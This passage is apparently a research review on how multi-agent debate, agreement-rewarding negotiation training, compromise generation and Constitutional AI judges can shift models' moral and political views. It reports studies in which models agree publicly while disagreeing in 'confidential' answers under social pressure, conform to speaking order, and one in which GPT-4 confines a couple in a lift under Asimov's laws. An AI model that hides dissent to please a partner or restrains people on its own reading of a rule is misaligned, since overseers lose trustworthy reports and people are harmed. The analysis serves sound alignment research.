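*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* uses 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. The researchers chose the posts that divided readers most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated them in pairs for up to four rounds. The possible verdicts were that the poster, the other side, both or nobody was at fault, or that the post gave too little information.

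When both models answered at the same time and then read each other's answers, GPT revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28 to 41%. GPT was also the most lenient toward the person posting. In its debates with Claude, GPT initially blamed the other party in 79% of dilemmas, compared with 56% for Claude.

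Training data made from the verdicts the models agreed on would mostly contain GPT's first verdicts. GPT and Claude agreed immediately on 661 dilemmas, agreed later on 245 and never agreed on 94. GPT changed its verdict in only 31, so at least 214 of the 245 later agreements settled on its first verdict. In total, at least 875 of the 906 agreements matched GPT's first verdict.

The researchers then made the models take turns, so that the second could read the first one's answer before giving its own. With Claude first, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, so GPT had either accepted Claude's opening verdict or shared it. A developer who kept the agreed verdicts would have a dataset of mostly Claude's judgments. If each model's opening verdicts stayed the same, the share of verdicts in it that cleared the poster and blamed the other side would fall from about 79% to about 56%, with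 no change in the models or the dilemmas. This is a rough estimate, because the debates without agreement may not be typical.

When the order was reversed and GPT answered first, only 40% of debates ended in the first round, compared with 66% when neither model could see the other's answer. In the researchers' statistical model, each verdict already given in a round multiplied the odds that GPT would choose the same one by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, almost no effect, for Claude. GPT therefore conformed most when answers were sequential, although it had conformed least when they were simultaneous. These results suggest that conformity depends heavily on the debate format, whereas Okawa treats it as a constant for each model.

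Speaking order also affected the verdict in three-way debates. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of debates ended with a verdict that cleared the poster and blamed the other side. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

The models' explanations differed, as did their verdicts. GPT appealed more often to consent, personal boundaries and honest communication, Claude to constructive dialogue and resolving conflict, and Gemini to empathy. When Claude or Gemini changed its verdict, it often adopted GPT's language of personal liberty too. Another model labelled the values in the explanations, and its labels overlapped only moderately with a human annotator's, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single label. SFT on the full explanations would teach a student model these priorities along with the verdicts.

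Gemini's results complicate the choice of a matched control. When asked alone, Gemini cleared the poster and blamed the other side in about 27% of dilemmas. In the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had read any other answer, it did so in about 51%. The debate instructions alone seem to have nearly doubled the rate. A developer can use solo answers as the control to measure the effect of the whole procedure, including its instructions, or first-round answers to measure only the effect of the exchange.

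The researchers ran each experiment only once, and newer models have replaced all three debaters, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the difference between formats.

### Left, right and the arguments that models accept

The political studies test for a direction more explicitly. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, a separate judge model scored the agents' positions over ten rounds, and those without a party stayed closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. In the early rounds, all the agents leaned further right when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

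On most topics, Republican agents moved toward Democratic positions in their closing statements, after being told that the debate was ending. An ordinary prompt for another round did not have this effect. Developers often save only the last turn, so the closing instruction could affect the political lean of the whole dataset. On some topics, agents from the same party pushed each other to more extreme positions. Taubenfeld and colleagues had found that their Republican pairs became more moderate, so like-minded debaters do not reliably moderate one another.

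A much larger experiment separates an argument's politics from the position it supports. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen and Llama models in five-turn debates with simulated users. The users argued for and against 62 political propositions, with reasons typical of the left, centre or right. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state.

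For the same position, the models accepted a left-wing user's argument 13.6 percentage points more often than a right-wing user's. The gap was 27.5 points for users on the radical right. The models also accepted more arguments for progressive positions than for conservative ones, by 33 points after the first turn and 42 after the fifth. These figures suggest that some models favor one side's arguments on political questions, and in the tally model such a preference moves a group's average.

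The models may have preferred the left-wing arguments because they were stronger. Elbouanani and colleagues had people check that the arguments were of similar quality, and they also replayed thousands of debates between real people on Debate.org. The models preferred left-wing participants in 61% of comparisons and right-wing participants in 33%, while the original human voters had picked winners much more evenly from the two sides. This is only moderate evidence that argument quality doesn't explain the models' preference, because the voters had political views of their own.

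The preference was also easy to change. After training on political articles from Wikipedia, one Qwen model still favoured left-wing users by 13.1 points. After training on matching articles from Grokipedia, the AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, it favoured right-wing users by 1.2 points. Neither set of articles contained debates, so this is weak evidence about the effects of deliberation data. But a developer cannot assume that a model leans left just because it is a debater.

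*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), a large study, found that simulated communities of agents drifted right on 20 political statements with three of the four models tested. Each community had 32 agents, each with a profile based on a real person. The agents exchanged messages for eight rounds and knew whether each sender was friendly.

This may not contradict the drift toward the model's default that Taubenfeld and colleagues found. A community that starts to the left of a model's default would move right toward it, even if the default itself were left of centre. Giving each model the same statements without a profile would be a simple check. Until then, the claim that AI debates move left is too general, because the direction depends on the model, the starting positions and the questions.

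### Public agreement in newer models

Most of the debaters so far are small or old by current standards, and Qian found that groups containing GPT-5.6 rarely changed their choices. But a debate can also change what a model will say in front of others. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At every turn, an agent gave one answer for its partner to see and another that was presented to it as confidential.

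The two answers took different sides in about 3% of cases when the agents had only their roles, such as a senior and a junior researcher deciding whether to submit a paper. When the researchers added a reason to please the partner, such as a future grant, this rose to roughly 40% for the agent under pressure. The rate was about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding background that strengthened an agent's own position had no such effect, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the increase.

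Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the confidential answer as the model's real belief, since it is another output given to a different audience. But a developer saves the public transcript, and training on it would teach a student model to agree in situations where its teacher, asked in confidence, disagreed. Debates between equal copies contain less pressure to agree than role-played committees and workplaces do.

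### When a shift is an error

Changing minds is much of the purpose of discussion, so a change of mind is not always a fault. El and colleagues found that on mathematics problems, wrong majorities became right more often than right majorities became wrong. Agents with the correct answer also had more influence on their neighbours. A group that comes to accept more harm for the greater good, or moves politically left or right, might likewise have found better reasons.

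The mathematics result does not show whether models' shifts on moral and political questions are improvements. The same models that moved toward correct answers in mathematics also drifted on political statements, but only the mathematics problems had an answer key to check the change against. All six models in Keshmirian's study shifted in the same direction, but this is weak evidence of improvement because models with similar training could share a mistake.

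A developer can run a partial test without an answer key by changing something that gives no reason for either side and seeing whether the result changes. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) did this with 78 moral dilemmas by proposing a position the model had not chosen and varying only who supposedly held it, which has no bearing on the dilemma. GPT-4o adopted the position in 91% of cases when told it was its own earlier answer, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it was another AI's. Newer models were much less susceptible. The gap in adoption rates between positions attributed to the model itself and to another AI was 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4, though it was 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max.

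They also placed a model among three copies of itself with assigned positions. GPT-5.4 became more confident in its first answer when two copies opposed it and one agreed. When all three opposed it, the probability of its first answer fell by 0.38. Wang and Koch argue that the number of supporters is not evidence. That is too strong as a general rule, because agreement among independent judges is some evidence. It fits copies of one model better, since their errors are highly correlated. This experiment also isolates the effect of numbers less well than the one with labels, because a third opponent adds a third argument.

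By this standard, much of the movement in the Reddit debates is suspect. If Claude's verdict prevails when Claude speaks first and GPT's prevails when both answer together, the format is influencing an outcome that should depend on the arguments. Passing the test would not prove that a shift is right, because the same bad argument could sway a model in every order and under every label.

Even an improvement can count as value drift if the developer did not intend it. Keshmirian and colleagues give the example of medical agents that become willing to sacrifice one patient to benefit others, despite a doctor's duty to do no harm. Some philosophers would defend that view, but a hospital would still want to know that its model had changed in this way and to decide for itself whether to accept the change.

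### Comparison with human deliberation

Another way to judge a shift is to ask whether people move in the same direction under good conditions, which deliberative polls are designed to provide. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about a policy may still accept this as a fair way to change opinions.

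Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used four such polls in *DeliberationBench* as a standard for the influence of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Most discussed an assigned policy topic, while a control group talked about travel. They compared the average change in opinion on 65 proposals with the change in the original polls. Opinions tended to move in the same direction after policy conversations as they had after deliberation. This association was statistically significant for both sets of proposals and did not appear in the control group.

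The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chatbot conversations left the gap about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear.

Their result gives some reason to think that these models' influence on American users is not simply manipulation. It does not justify a shift in models' views during a debate with each other, because the experiment measured only changes in people's opinions. A closer comparison would measure how a model's stance on the 65 proposals changes after a debate and compare that with the change in the polls. Even if the two changes matched closely, the reason for the model's shift would remain uncertain, because copies of one model are not a representative sample of citizens with different experiences.

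Using the polls as a training target would also be a mistake, and Hewitt and colleagues advise against it. A model sometimes gives better information than a poll's briefing material, and training it to match the poll would then penalise it for being right. Poll results also go out of date. The benchmark leaves out immigration because the relevant facts have changed since the last poll, so it provides no standard for answers about whether to close the borders.

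## Compromise procedures that reward agreement

A negotiation yields a compromise only if the two sides settle, whereas a debate yields usable training data even when it ends in disagreement. A developer can get more compromises by rewarding agreement itself. This may teach a model to resolve conflicts, or to settle when it should not. The experiment by Anantaprayoon and colleagues is the most direct case of rewarding agreement, because its model scores nothing without a deal.

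### How the negotiation works

The experiment starts with 1,100 dilemmas written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. About 30% are high-stakes professional decisions, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Another 40% are about personal relationships, and the rest are about everyday etiquette, such as what to do about a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. The researchers also had a model write 25 pairs of opposing personas. Some pairs set low cost against high quality, or speed against perfection. Others differ only in presentation, such as a formal business memo and a casual conversation.

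For each dilemma, the program picks one pair of personas and runs eight separate negotiations between them. In each, the model in training negotiates with a frozen copy of itself. Under their instructions, both agents must serve their own persona, take account of the other's aims and advance Collective Agency, the training objective. Each agent sees only the two most recent turns. When GPT-4o-mini judges that they have agreed, the model in training writes up the plan for scoring. A negotiation still unresolved after seven turns scores zero. GRPO then compares the eight scores.

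GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the reference. Anantaprayoon and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero because earlier work had found that the penalty restricts exploration. The algorithm still discourages large changes in any single update, but not a large change that builds up over many small updates.

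### Eight negotiations over one dilemma

Suppose four of the eight negotiations end in agreement and score 4, while the other four fail and score 0. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is also 2, so the advantages are:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{agree}} = \frac{4-2}{2} = +1 \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{0-2}{2} = -1$$

Training makes every word of the failed dialogues less probable, whatever the reason for the failure. One persona in the set puts personal gain above everything else, and another covertly steers the plan to benefit a secret third party. An agent that refuses to go along with such a partner gets the same −1 as an agent that holds out for a more formal memo.

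A milder penalty would not necessarily help. If failures scored 3 instead of 0, the mean would be 3.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. When all the agreements get one score and all the failures get a lower one, the size of the gap cancels out and only the number of failures $k$ matters:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{agree}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{8-k}} \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{8-k}{k}}$$

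| Failures out of eight | Advantage of each agreement | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | none | 0 |

A model that refuses to settle in all eight negotiations learns nothing from the dilemma and keeps its position, while one that refuses only once is strongly trained against refusing again. The reward is therefore more likely to weaken principles that a model upholds only some of the time than those it always upholds.

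Length adds to the effect, because the training formula gives every word equal weight. Failed negotiations run for all seven turns, whereas successful ones in this experiment took about two. The four failures in the example therefore supply 28 of the 36 turns, and if turns are equally long, training discourages more than three times as much text as it encourages.

Only about 3% of the training negotiations failed, and these failures had an average advantage of −1.69. A single failure in a group of eight would usually get a larger penalty, which suggests that failures clustered on the dilemmas and persona pairs where agreement was hardest. The pair that set a perfectly orderly plan against randomness reached agreement only 82.5% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the easiest pair. About a quarter of the negotiations had no effect on training because all eight in the group scored the same.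 The remaining 72% were mostly successes that differed in score. The penalty for disagreement was thus severe where it applied, but most of the training signal came from ranking one agreement above another.

### What the negotiator gained

Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, for 1,900 steps. On dilemmas held back from training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average negotiation shortened from 2.3 turns to 1.9. The model mainly learned to avoid bad negotiations. The worst score in each group rose from about 1.6 to 3.9 on average, while the best was already high early in training.

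GPT-5.2 compared how the trained model and the original model handled conflicts. With some randomness in the answers, it preferred the trained model in 63% of the comparisons it decided. Without randomness, it preferred the trained model in 57%, but the results varied so much between runs that this preference could easily be due to chance. A second model, trained toward Collective Agency without negotiation, won only about 40% of comparisons against the original. This second model's result is the best evidence for the method, because training toward a value in isolation seems to have made the model worse at resolving conflicts, while negotiation training did not.

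The second model was a poor control, however, because more than its prompts differed. It scored its own answers instead of having GPT-4o-mini score them, and its training included the penalty for moving away from the starting model, with $\beta$ at 0.04.

In one published example, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. Reporting the confession would breach confidentiality, and silence would leave an innocent person in jail. The trained model recommends guiding the client to confess voluntarily and promises that this will free the prisoner without harming the therapeutic relationship. But if the client refuses, the therapist still faces the original dilemma. The judge, GPT-5.2, preferred this answer to the original model's partly because the original overpromised that the prisoner would go free, although both answers promise it. The original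 model avoided the hard case in much the same way, so negotiation training did not create this tendency, but it may have strengthened it, because a plan that appears to satisfy both sides scores well.

The researchers also tested instruction-following, mathematics and science, and found little change. They did not test the model's positions on political questions, or on moral questions apart from Collective Agency and conflict resolution, so the experiment cannot show whether rewarding agreement caused unintended value drift. They do acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

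### Where a lean could enter the bargain

Even if both agents negotiate in good faith, the set-up can favour one side through the personas, the midpoint between their positions, the test for agreement, the scoring rubric or the final write-up. Anantaprayoon and colleagues tested only the scoring for robustness, by comparing two judges. They reported agreement rates and scores for each persona pair, but not whose position prevailed.

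When a compromise is the midpoint between two personas' positions, it depends on which personas the developer chooses. In a made-up example, a country admits 100,000 immigrants a year and one persona wants to admit 50,000. If the other wants 150,000, the midpoint leaves the policy unchanged. If the other wants 450,000, the midpoint is 250,000. Choosing a different second persona has therefore moved the compromise by 150,000 immigrants a year.

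With more than two agents, numbers matter too. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, represent each proposal as a point in space and place the compromise between two coalitions at their weighted average:

$$p = \frac{n_i\,p_i + n_j\,p_j}{n_i + n_j}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the coalitions' positions and $n_i$ and $n_j$ their sizes. If three agents want 450,000 immigrants and one wants 50,000, the compromise is 350,000. The paper also describes this point as the one with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the two positions, but on a line, minimizing that sum would give the larger coalition's position and leave the minority with no influence. The average minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances.

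Briman and colleagues tested their approach in simulations where GPT-3.5 merged short sentences about global warming. Choosing the best of ten drafts produced a majority in 4.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.5 for a single draft. They measured speed and how far the result was from the members' preferences, but not whether it leaned politically. They left the problem of majority dominance to future work. With two copies of one model, neither side outnumbers the other, but their compromise could still move toward the model's default position, as the partisans did in the debates run by Taubenfeld and colleagues.

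GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the agents have agreed. Its instructions sensibly reject vague principles and unwilling surrender. They also count an agreement to disagree as a failure, so two agents who agree on the facts about immigration but still differ over fairness score zero. GPT-4o-mini can apply the rule against unwilling surrender only if the reluctance is visible in the text. In the experiments by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, agents under pressure often agreed in public while disagreeing in private. Anantaprayoon and colleagues do not report checking GPT-4o-mini's verdicts against human judgments.

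The scoring rubric adds values of its own. *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency* (2025) introduces Collective Agency as a value that goes beyond conventional norms such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Under the rubric, the top score goes to plans that advance knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality together and weaken none of them. The judge is instructed to reward "synthesis" over compromise, in which "everyone loses a little", and both rigidity and domination are grounds for a zero. Any decision about closing a border will disappoint somebody, but an answer that states this could score lower than one that claims everyone wins.

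To see whether the scores depended on the judge, Anantaprayoon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rescore 100 successful negotiations with the same rubric. It gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini in 28% of cases, and the correlation between the two was only 0.24. GPT-5.2 matched its own earlier scores 91% of the time, so it was not scoring at random. The researchers argue that the ranking holds because GPT-5.2's average score rises with each step in GPT-4o-mini's. But the rise can be small: for negotiations that GPT-4o-mini scored 4 and 5, GPT-5.2's averages were 3.42 and 3.58. Many training comparisons were between scores this close, so a different judge would often have picked different winners. On other topics, the differences between judges may also be political, since *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that judge models favour their own preferred stance on questions without a consensus.

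Finally, the agent in training always writes up the agreement, and it could describe the plan in a way that favours its own persona. Training does not directly adjust the words of the write-up, but the write-up determines the score for the whole dialogue. A simple test would be to have both agents write up the same agreement and compare the stances in the two versions.

### Statements that people had to approve

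Older systems measured agreement with data from people. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind asked small groups in the United Kingdom to write opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model drafted 16 statements that the group might endorse. A reward model, trained on people's ratings, then used each person's written opinion to predict how strongly that person would agree with each draft.

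The system combined the predictions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ into one score for the group:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the average. As $\alpha$ grows, the least satisfied person counts for more, until only that person matters. Suppose four people would rate a draft 7 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it 1, while all five would rate a second draft 5. The first draft has the higher average, 5.8 to 5, but with a large $\alpha$ the second scores higher. But the researchers found that the choice of $\alpha$ made no reliable difference to people's ratings.

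Bakker and colleagues took a different approach from the negotiation experiment when training their writing model. They fine-tuned it on statements that people rated highly for quality and deliberately did not filter by agreement, so that the statements would keep a variety of stances. The system selected for agreement only afterwards, when it picked one draft for a group. A developer who wants compromises can therefore select for agreement when the model is used, without rewarding agreement when training the writing model.

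People preferred the best of these statements to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. In 40.8% of the rounds where a group started out divided, everyone agreed at least somewhat with a statement. When the researchers secretly left some people's opinions out of the drafting, those people agreed with the result 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale but rated its quality about the same. This is good evidence that the statements reflected the particular group and were not just pleasant generalities.

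The successor to this system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, replaced the group score with a simulated ranked-choice election and let people criticise the winning statement before the system wrote a second draft. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%, although the mediators were not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, but did not change in a control condition where people only read one another's opinions.

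Tessler and colleagues also looked for political bias. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, so the shifts did not all favor one side of politics. To check whether the model was responsible, the researchers tested whether groups that received more statements on one side of an issue moved further toward that side, and found no significant relationship. This check is useful but limited, because if the model had influenced every group equally, there would have been little difference between groups to detect.

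### What happens to minority views

The Habermas Machine gave minority views at least proportional weight in its statements. The average minority made up 29% of its group and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues estimated these weights from numerical representations of each text's meaning, which tracked people's stated positions fairly well but not exactly.

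Participants' own opinions moved the other way, with the initial majority growing in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. A statement can therefore treat the minority view generously even as that view loses support, so a developer would need to measure the two separately.

Other measurements make it less clear whom such statements represent. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that 56.22% of the Habermas Machine's statements did not match the majority's position. This is not a fault in itself, since a compromise may differ from what the majority wanted. But the rate was almost the same (55.95%) for GPT-4.1 Nano, which had no special training for the task. On this measure, training on human ratings did not make the statements follow the majority more closely.

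Larger groups seem to be worse for minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model was worse at representing the views of people who considered themselves a minority than the views of everyone else. These were single summaries without a round of critiques, so they do not contradict the results for groups of five, but they do suggest that the critiques are worth keeping.

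Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. They also note that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism to ensure its drafts covered the range of opinion. If no draft contains a minority's view, a fair election among the drafts cannot help that minority.

### Teaching smaller models to compromise

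Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the compromise study closest to ordinary training practice, *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*. They had Claude 3 Opus write compromises for 2,400 pairs of views about public places, in which one person felt safe or welcome and the other did not. They then trained two smaller models on the results.

When researchers simply asked Claude for a compromise, its suggestions often favoured one side. In one example, the first person valued a park's openness and sense of community, and the second wanted stricter leash laws and fines. All four of Claude's suggestions were about dogs. The researchers attribute this to a preference for specific complaints over broad concerns. If this pattern holds generally, compromise data would favour whoever makes the most concrete demand. That bias is not inherently political, but it could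 become political on topics where one side usually asks for rules and the other for restraint.

To correct the imbalance, the researchers trained a separate model to score how closely each compromise matched each person's perspective. They gave Claude these scores and asked it to revise. Their measure of neutrality was the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{neutrality gap} = |\,\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B\,|$$

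A gap of zero means the compromise is equally close to both views, but it may not be close to either. A compromise that scores 0.2 with both people has a smaller gap than one that scores 0.9 with one and 0.7 with the other, although the second serves both better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that future work should also raise the scores.

Fifty people rated a sample of the compromises, each from the viewpoint of one assigned party. The method with feedback supplied two of the four generated options in each set, so it would have received about half of the first choices by chance. It received 77%, while the simple request received 5%. This is reasonable evidence that the feedback helped. However, the raters were imagining someone else's reaction, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine experiments judged statements about their own opinions.

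The two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, first learned to imitate the selected compromises. Further training raised the probability of those compromises and lowered that of the models' own weaker attempts. The researchers abandoned direct preference optimization (DPO) for this step because it made the models forget too much. After training, the models' wording was closer to that of the selected compromises, and Mistral's neutrality gap shrank. But the researchers measured this gap with the same scoring model that had guided the creation of the training data, and people did not rate the smaller models' answers. The researchers also did not test whether the models' positions on other subjects had changed.

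Their data would support a better test, because Claude wrote compromises for the same pairs of views both with and without the feedback. Training one copy of a model on each set and comparing the copies' answers to unrelated political and moral questions would show whether the balancing step has wider effects. A third copy, trained on Claude's ordinary advice about the same places, would be a matched control for the effect of training on compromises at all.

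### When agreement is worth rewarding

Compromise data has advantages over debate data decided by majority vote. A vote turns the minority's answer into a bad example, while a good compromise keeps both sides' concerns in the text that the model learns from. Many conflicts also leave everyone worse off if they continue. Two neighbours who cannot agree on park rules may get no improvements, and a model that helps them find a workable plan is more useful than one that restates their disagreement.

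The benefit is less clear when one side is right. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) gave agents puzzles with known answers about the weights of blocks. In preliminary tests, rewarding the agents for consensus often made their answers less accurate. The researchers instead rewarded only success at the task. A moral dilemma has no known correct answer to check against, so a similar loss of accuracy could go unnoticed.

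Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Tessler and colleagues reply to a similar worry by saying that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. This reasonably defends the Habermas Machine, whose statements can describe several views, but it does not apply to the negotiation experiment, where an agreement to disagree scores zero.

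A developer could change that rule and let the judge score a well-explained refusal. As the arithmetic above shows, partial credit would not be enough if refusals always scored below agreements, so a justified refusal would have to be able to outscore a bad deal. If four refusals scored 4 and four agreements scored 2, the advantages would reverse and training would favour the refusals. The judge would then have to decide which refusals were justified, so its values would determine which principles the model learned to keep.

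## Model-written critiques and verdicts under written principles

A judge that decides which refusals are justified needs a standard, and a developer can write one down. In Constitutional AI, the standard is a list of principles that a model applies when it criticises drafts and compares answers. Anyone can read the list, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the method as more transparent than relying on crowdworkers' choices. But a model has to interpret the principles hundreds of thousands of times, and a bias in its interpretation enters the training data without appearing in the list.

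### From the draft to the reward

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote another 140,335. The draft answers depended on the prompts and the model's earlier training, not on the principles.

For the critique, a program picks one of 16 principles at random. Under one of them, the model has to look for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The principle lists the kinds of fault to look for, but the model has to decide what each word covers and whether it applies to the draft. If a draft recommends tighter border controls, one model might call that harmful to refugees and another might find nothing wrong. Bai and colleagues noticed that the critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, although the revisions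 were generally less harmful than the drafts.

The revision instruction specifies what the model should remove, but not what should replace it. The model could replace a call for tighter borders with a summary of both sides, an argument for open borders or a refusal, and any of these might satisfy the principle. The model critiques and revises its response four times for each prompt, with a new principle each time.

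Bai and colleagues also had the model revise drafts without writing a critique first. With small models, the critiques led to less harmful revisions, but with large ones they made no noticeable difference. This comparison is close to a matched control for the critique step, but it covered only harmlessness, so the critiques could still have changed the positions the revisions took.

In the SFT step, a pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions from all four rounds, roughly 731,000 texts, along with ordinary helpful answers. This step uses no principles, so the model learns whatever the revisions have in common, which could include a tone or a political stance as well as the absence of harmful advice.

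The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them under another random principle. Under one principle, it chooses the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", relying on its own idea of a wise person. Its confidence also affects training, because the label is the probability it gives each answer. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, those probabilities were almost 0 or 1. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, since the trained model otherwise gave more extreme answers. The strength of the training signal therefore depended partly on this limit, which is not in any of the principles.

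Finally, a reward model learns harmlessness from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons. During reinforcement learning it scores new answers without using the principles. Too much training against it made the model overly harsh towards some users and prone to stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. So the wording does affect the answers, even though the model fills in much of the meaning.

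### One rule, several readings

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, show how much a model can read into a rule. They had GPT-4 operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. When told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them under the same laws, on the grounds that more confinement might do more harm than good.

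To measure the problem, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five open models whether replies in real chatbot conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Such disagreement occurred in more than 85% of conversations for two rules, one about recognising universal equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit.

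These figures probably overstate the disagreement about values. The original rules ask for a choice between two answers, and He and colleagues turned each into a requirement for a single answer. It is hard to say whether a reply about spreadsheets "recognises" universal equality, so some models may have disagreed only about whether the rule was relevant. But Constitutional AI has a similar weakness, because it draws principles at random without checking whether they fit the conversation.

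The readings that models share matter more for directional drift than the ones they dispute. All five models tended to read rules broadly, although most of them read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. He and colleagues reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules by telling the models which method of interpretation to use, such as following the literal text. Specifying a method puts one more value choice in writing, where people can object to it, but it doesn't make the readings correct.

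### How newer pipelines differ

Newer methods keep the written principles but apply them at different stages. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version that drops the critiques and revisions and trains only on comparisons made by an AI. This removes one way for a model's values to enter the data but makes its comparisons more important.

Other pipelines also drop the separate reward model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a judge model evaluates each new answer during training, and its verdict is the reward. This removes the distortion a reward model can introduce, but the judge's preferences now directly affect every update.

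*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduces the constitution from the start of pretraining. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) use language models to condense people's reasons for preferring certain answers, and their general statements about how AI should behave, into a short constitution. One model therefore influences the wording of the principles that another model applies.

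### Why more verdicts do not remove a bias

A single verdict can be wrong by chance, and developers deal with this by collecting many. That works for random errors but not for a consistent preference. The score that a judge gives an answer has three parts:

$$\text{reward} = q + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the answer, $b$ is the judge's bias for or against it, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages zero. On a contested question, $q$ can include only qualities the developer wants, such as accuracy, clarity and fair treatment of both sides.

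Suppose one answer on immigration sets out both sides and has a quality of 5.0. Another argues for open borders and has a quality of 4.8, but the judge has a bias of 0.5 in its favour. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1, the better answer wins this often:

| Scores averaged per answer | Random error only | Random error and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 10 | 67% | 25% |
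| 100 | 92% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Averaging verdicts removes $\varepsilon$ and leaves $q + b$, which is 5.0 for the balanced answer and 5.3 for the other, so more verdicts make the wrong result more certain. Likewise, if thousands of pairs in a dataset contain the same kind of choice, the model is trained on a pattern that consistently favors one kind of answer.

The bias affects the outcome only when it favors one answer over the other, so a political bias has little effect when the two answers don't differ in values.

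Human raters have biases too, and a group from one country or profession may share them. But the biases of raters with opposing politics partly cancel out, whereas a single judge model applies the same bias to every comparison. Bai and colleagues found that sampling from 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using one. Sampling can average out the effects of particular wordings, but not a preference that the feedback model shows under all of them. Kenton and colleagues collected eight verdicts on each answer, which also reduces random error but not consistent bias.

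### Judges that reward style

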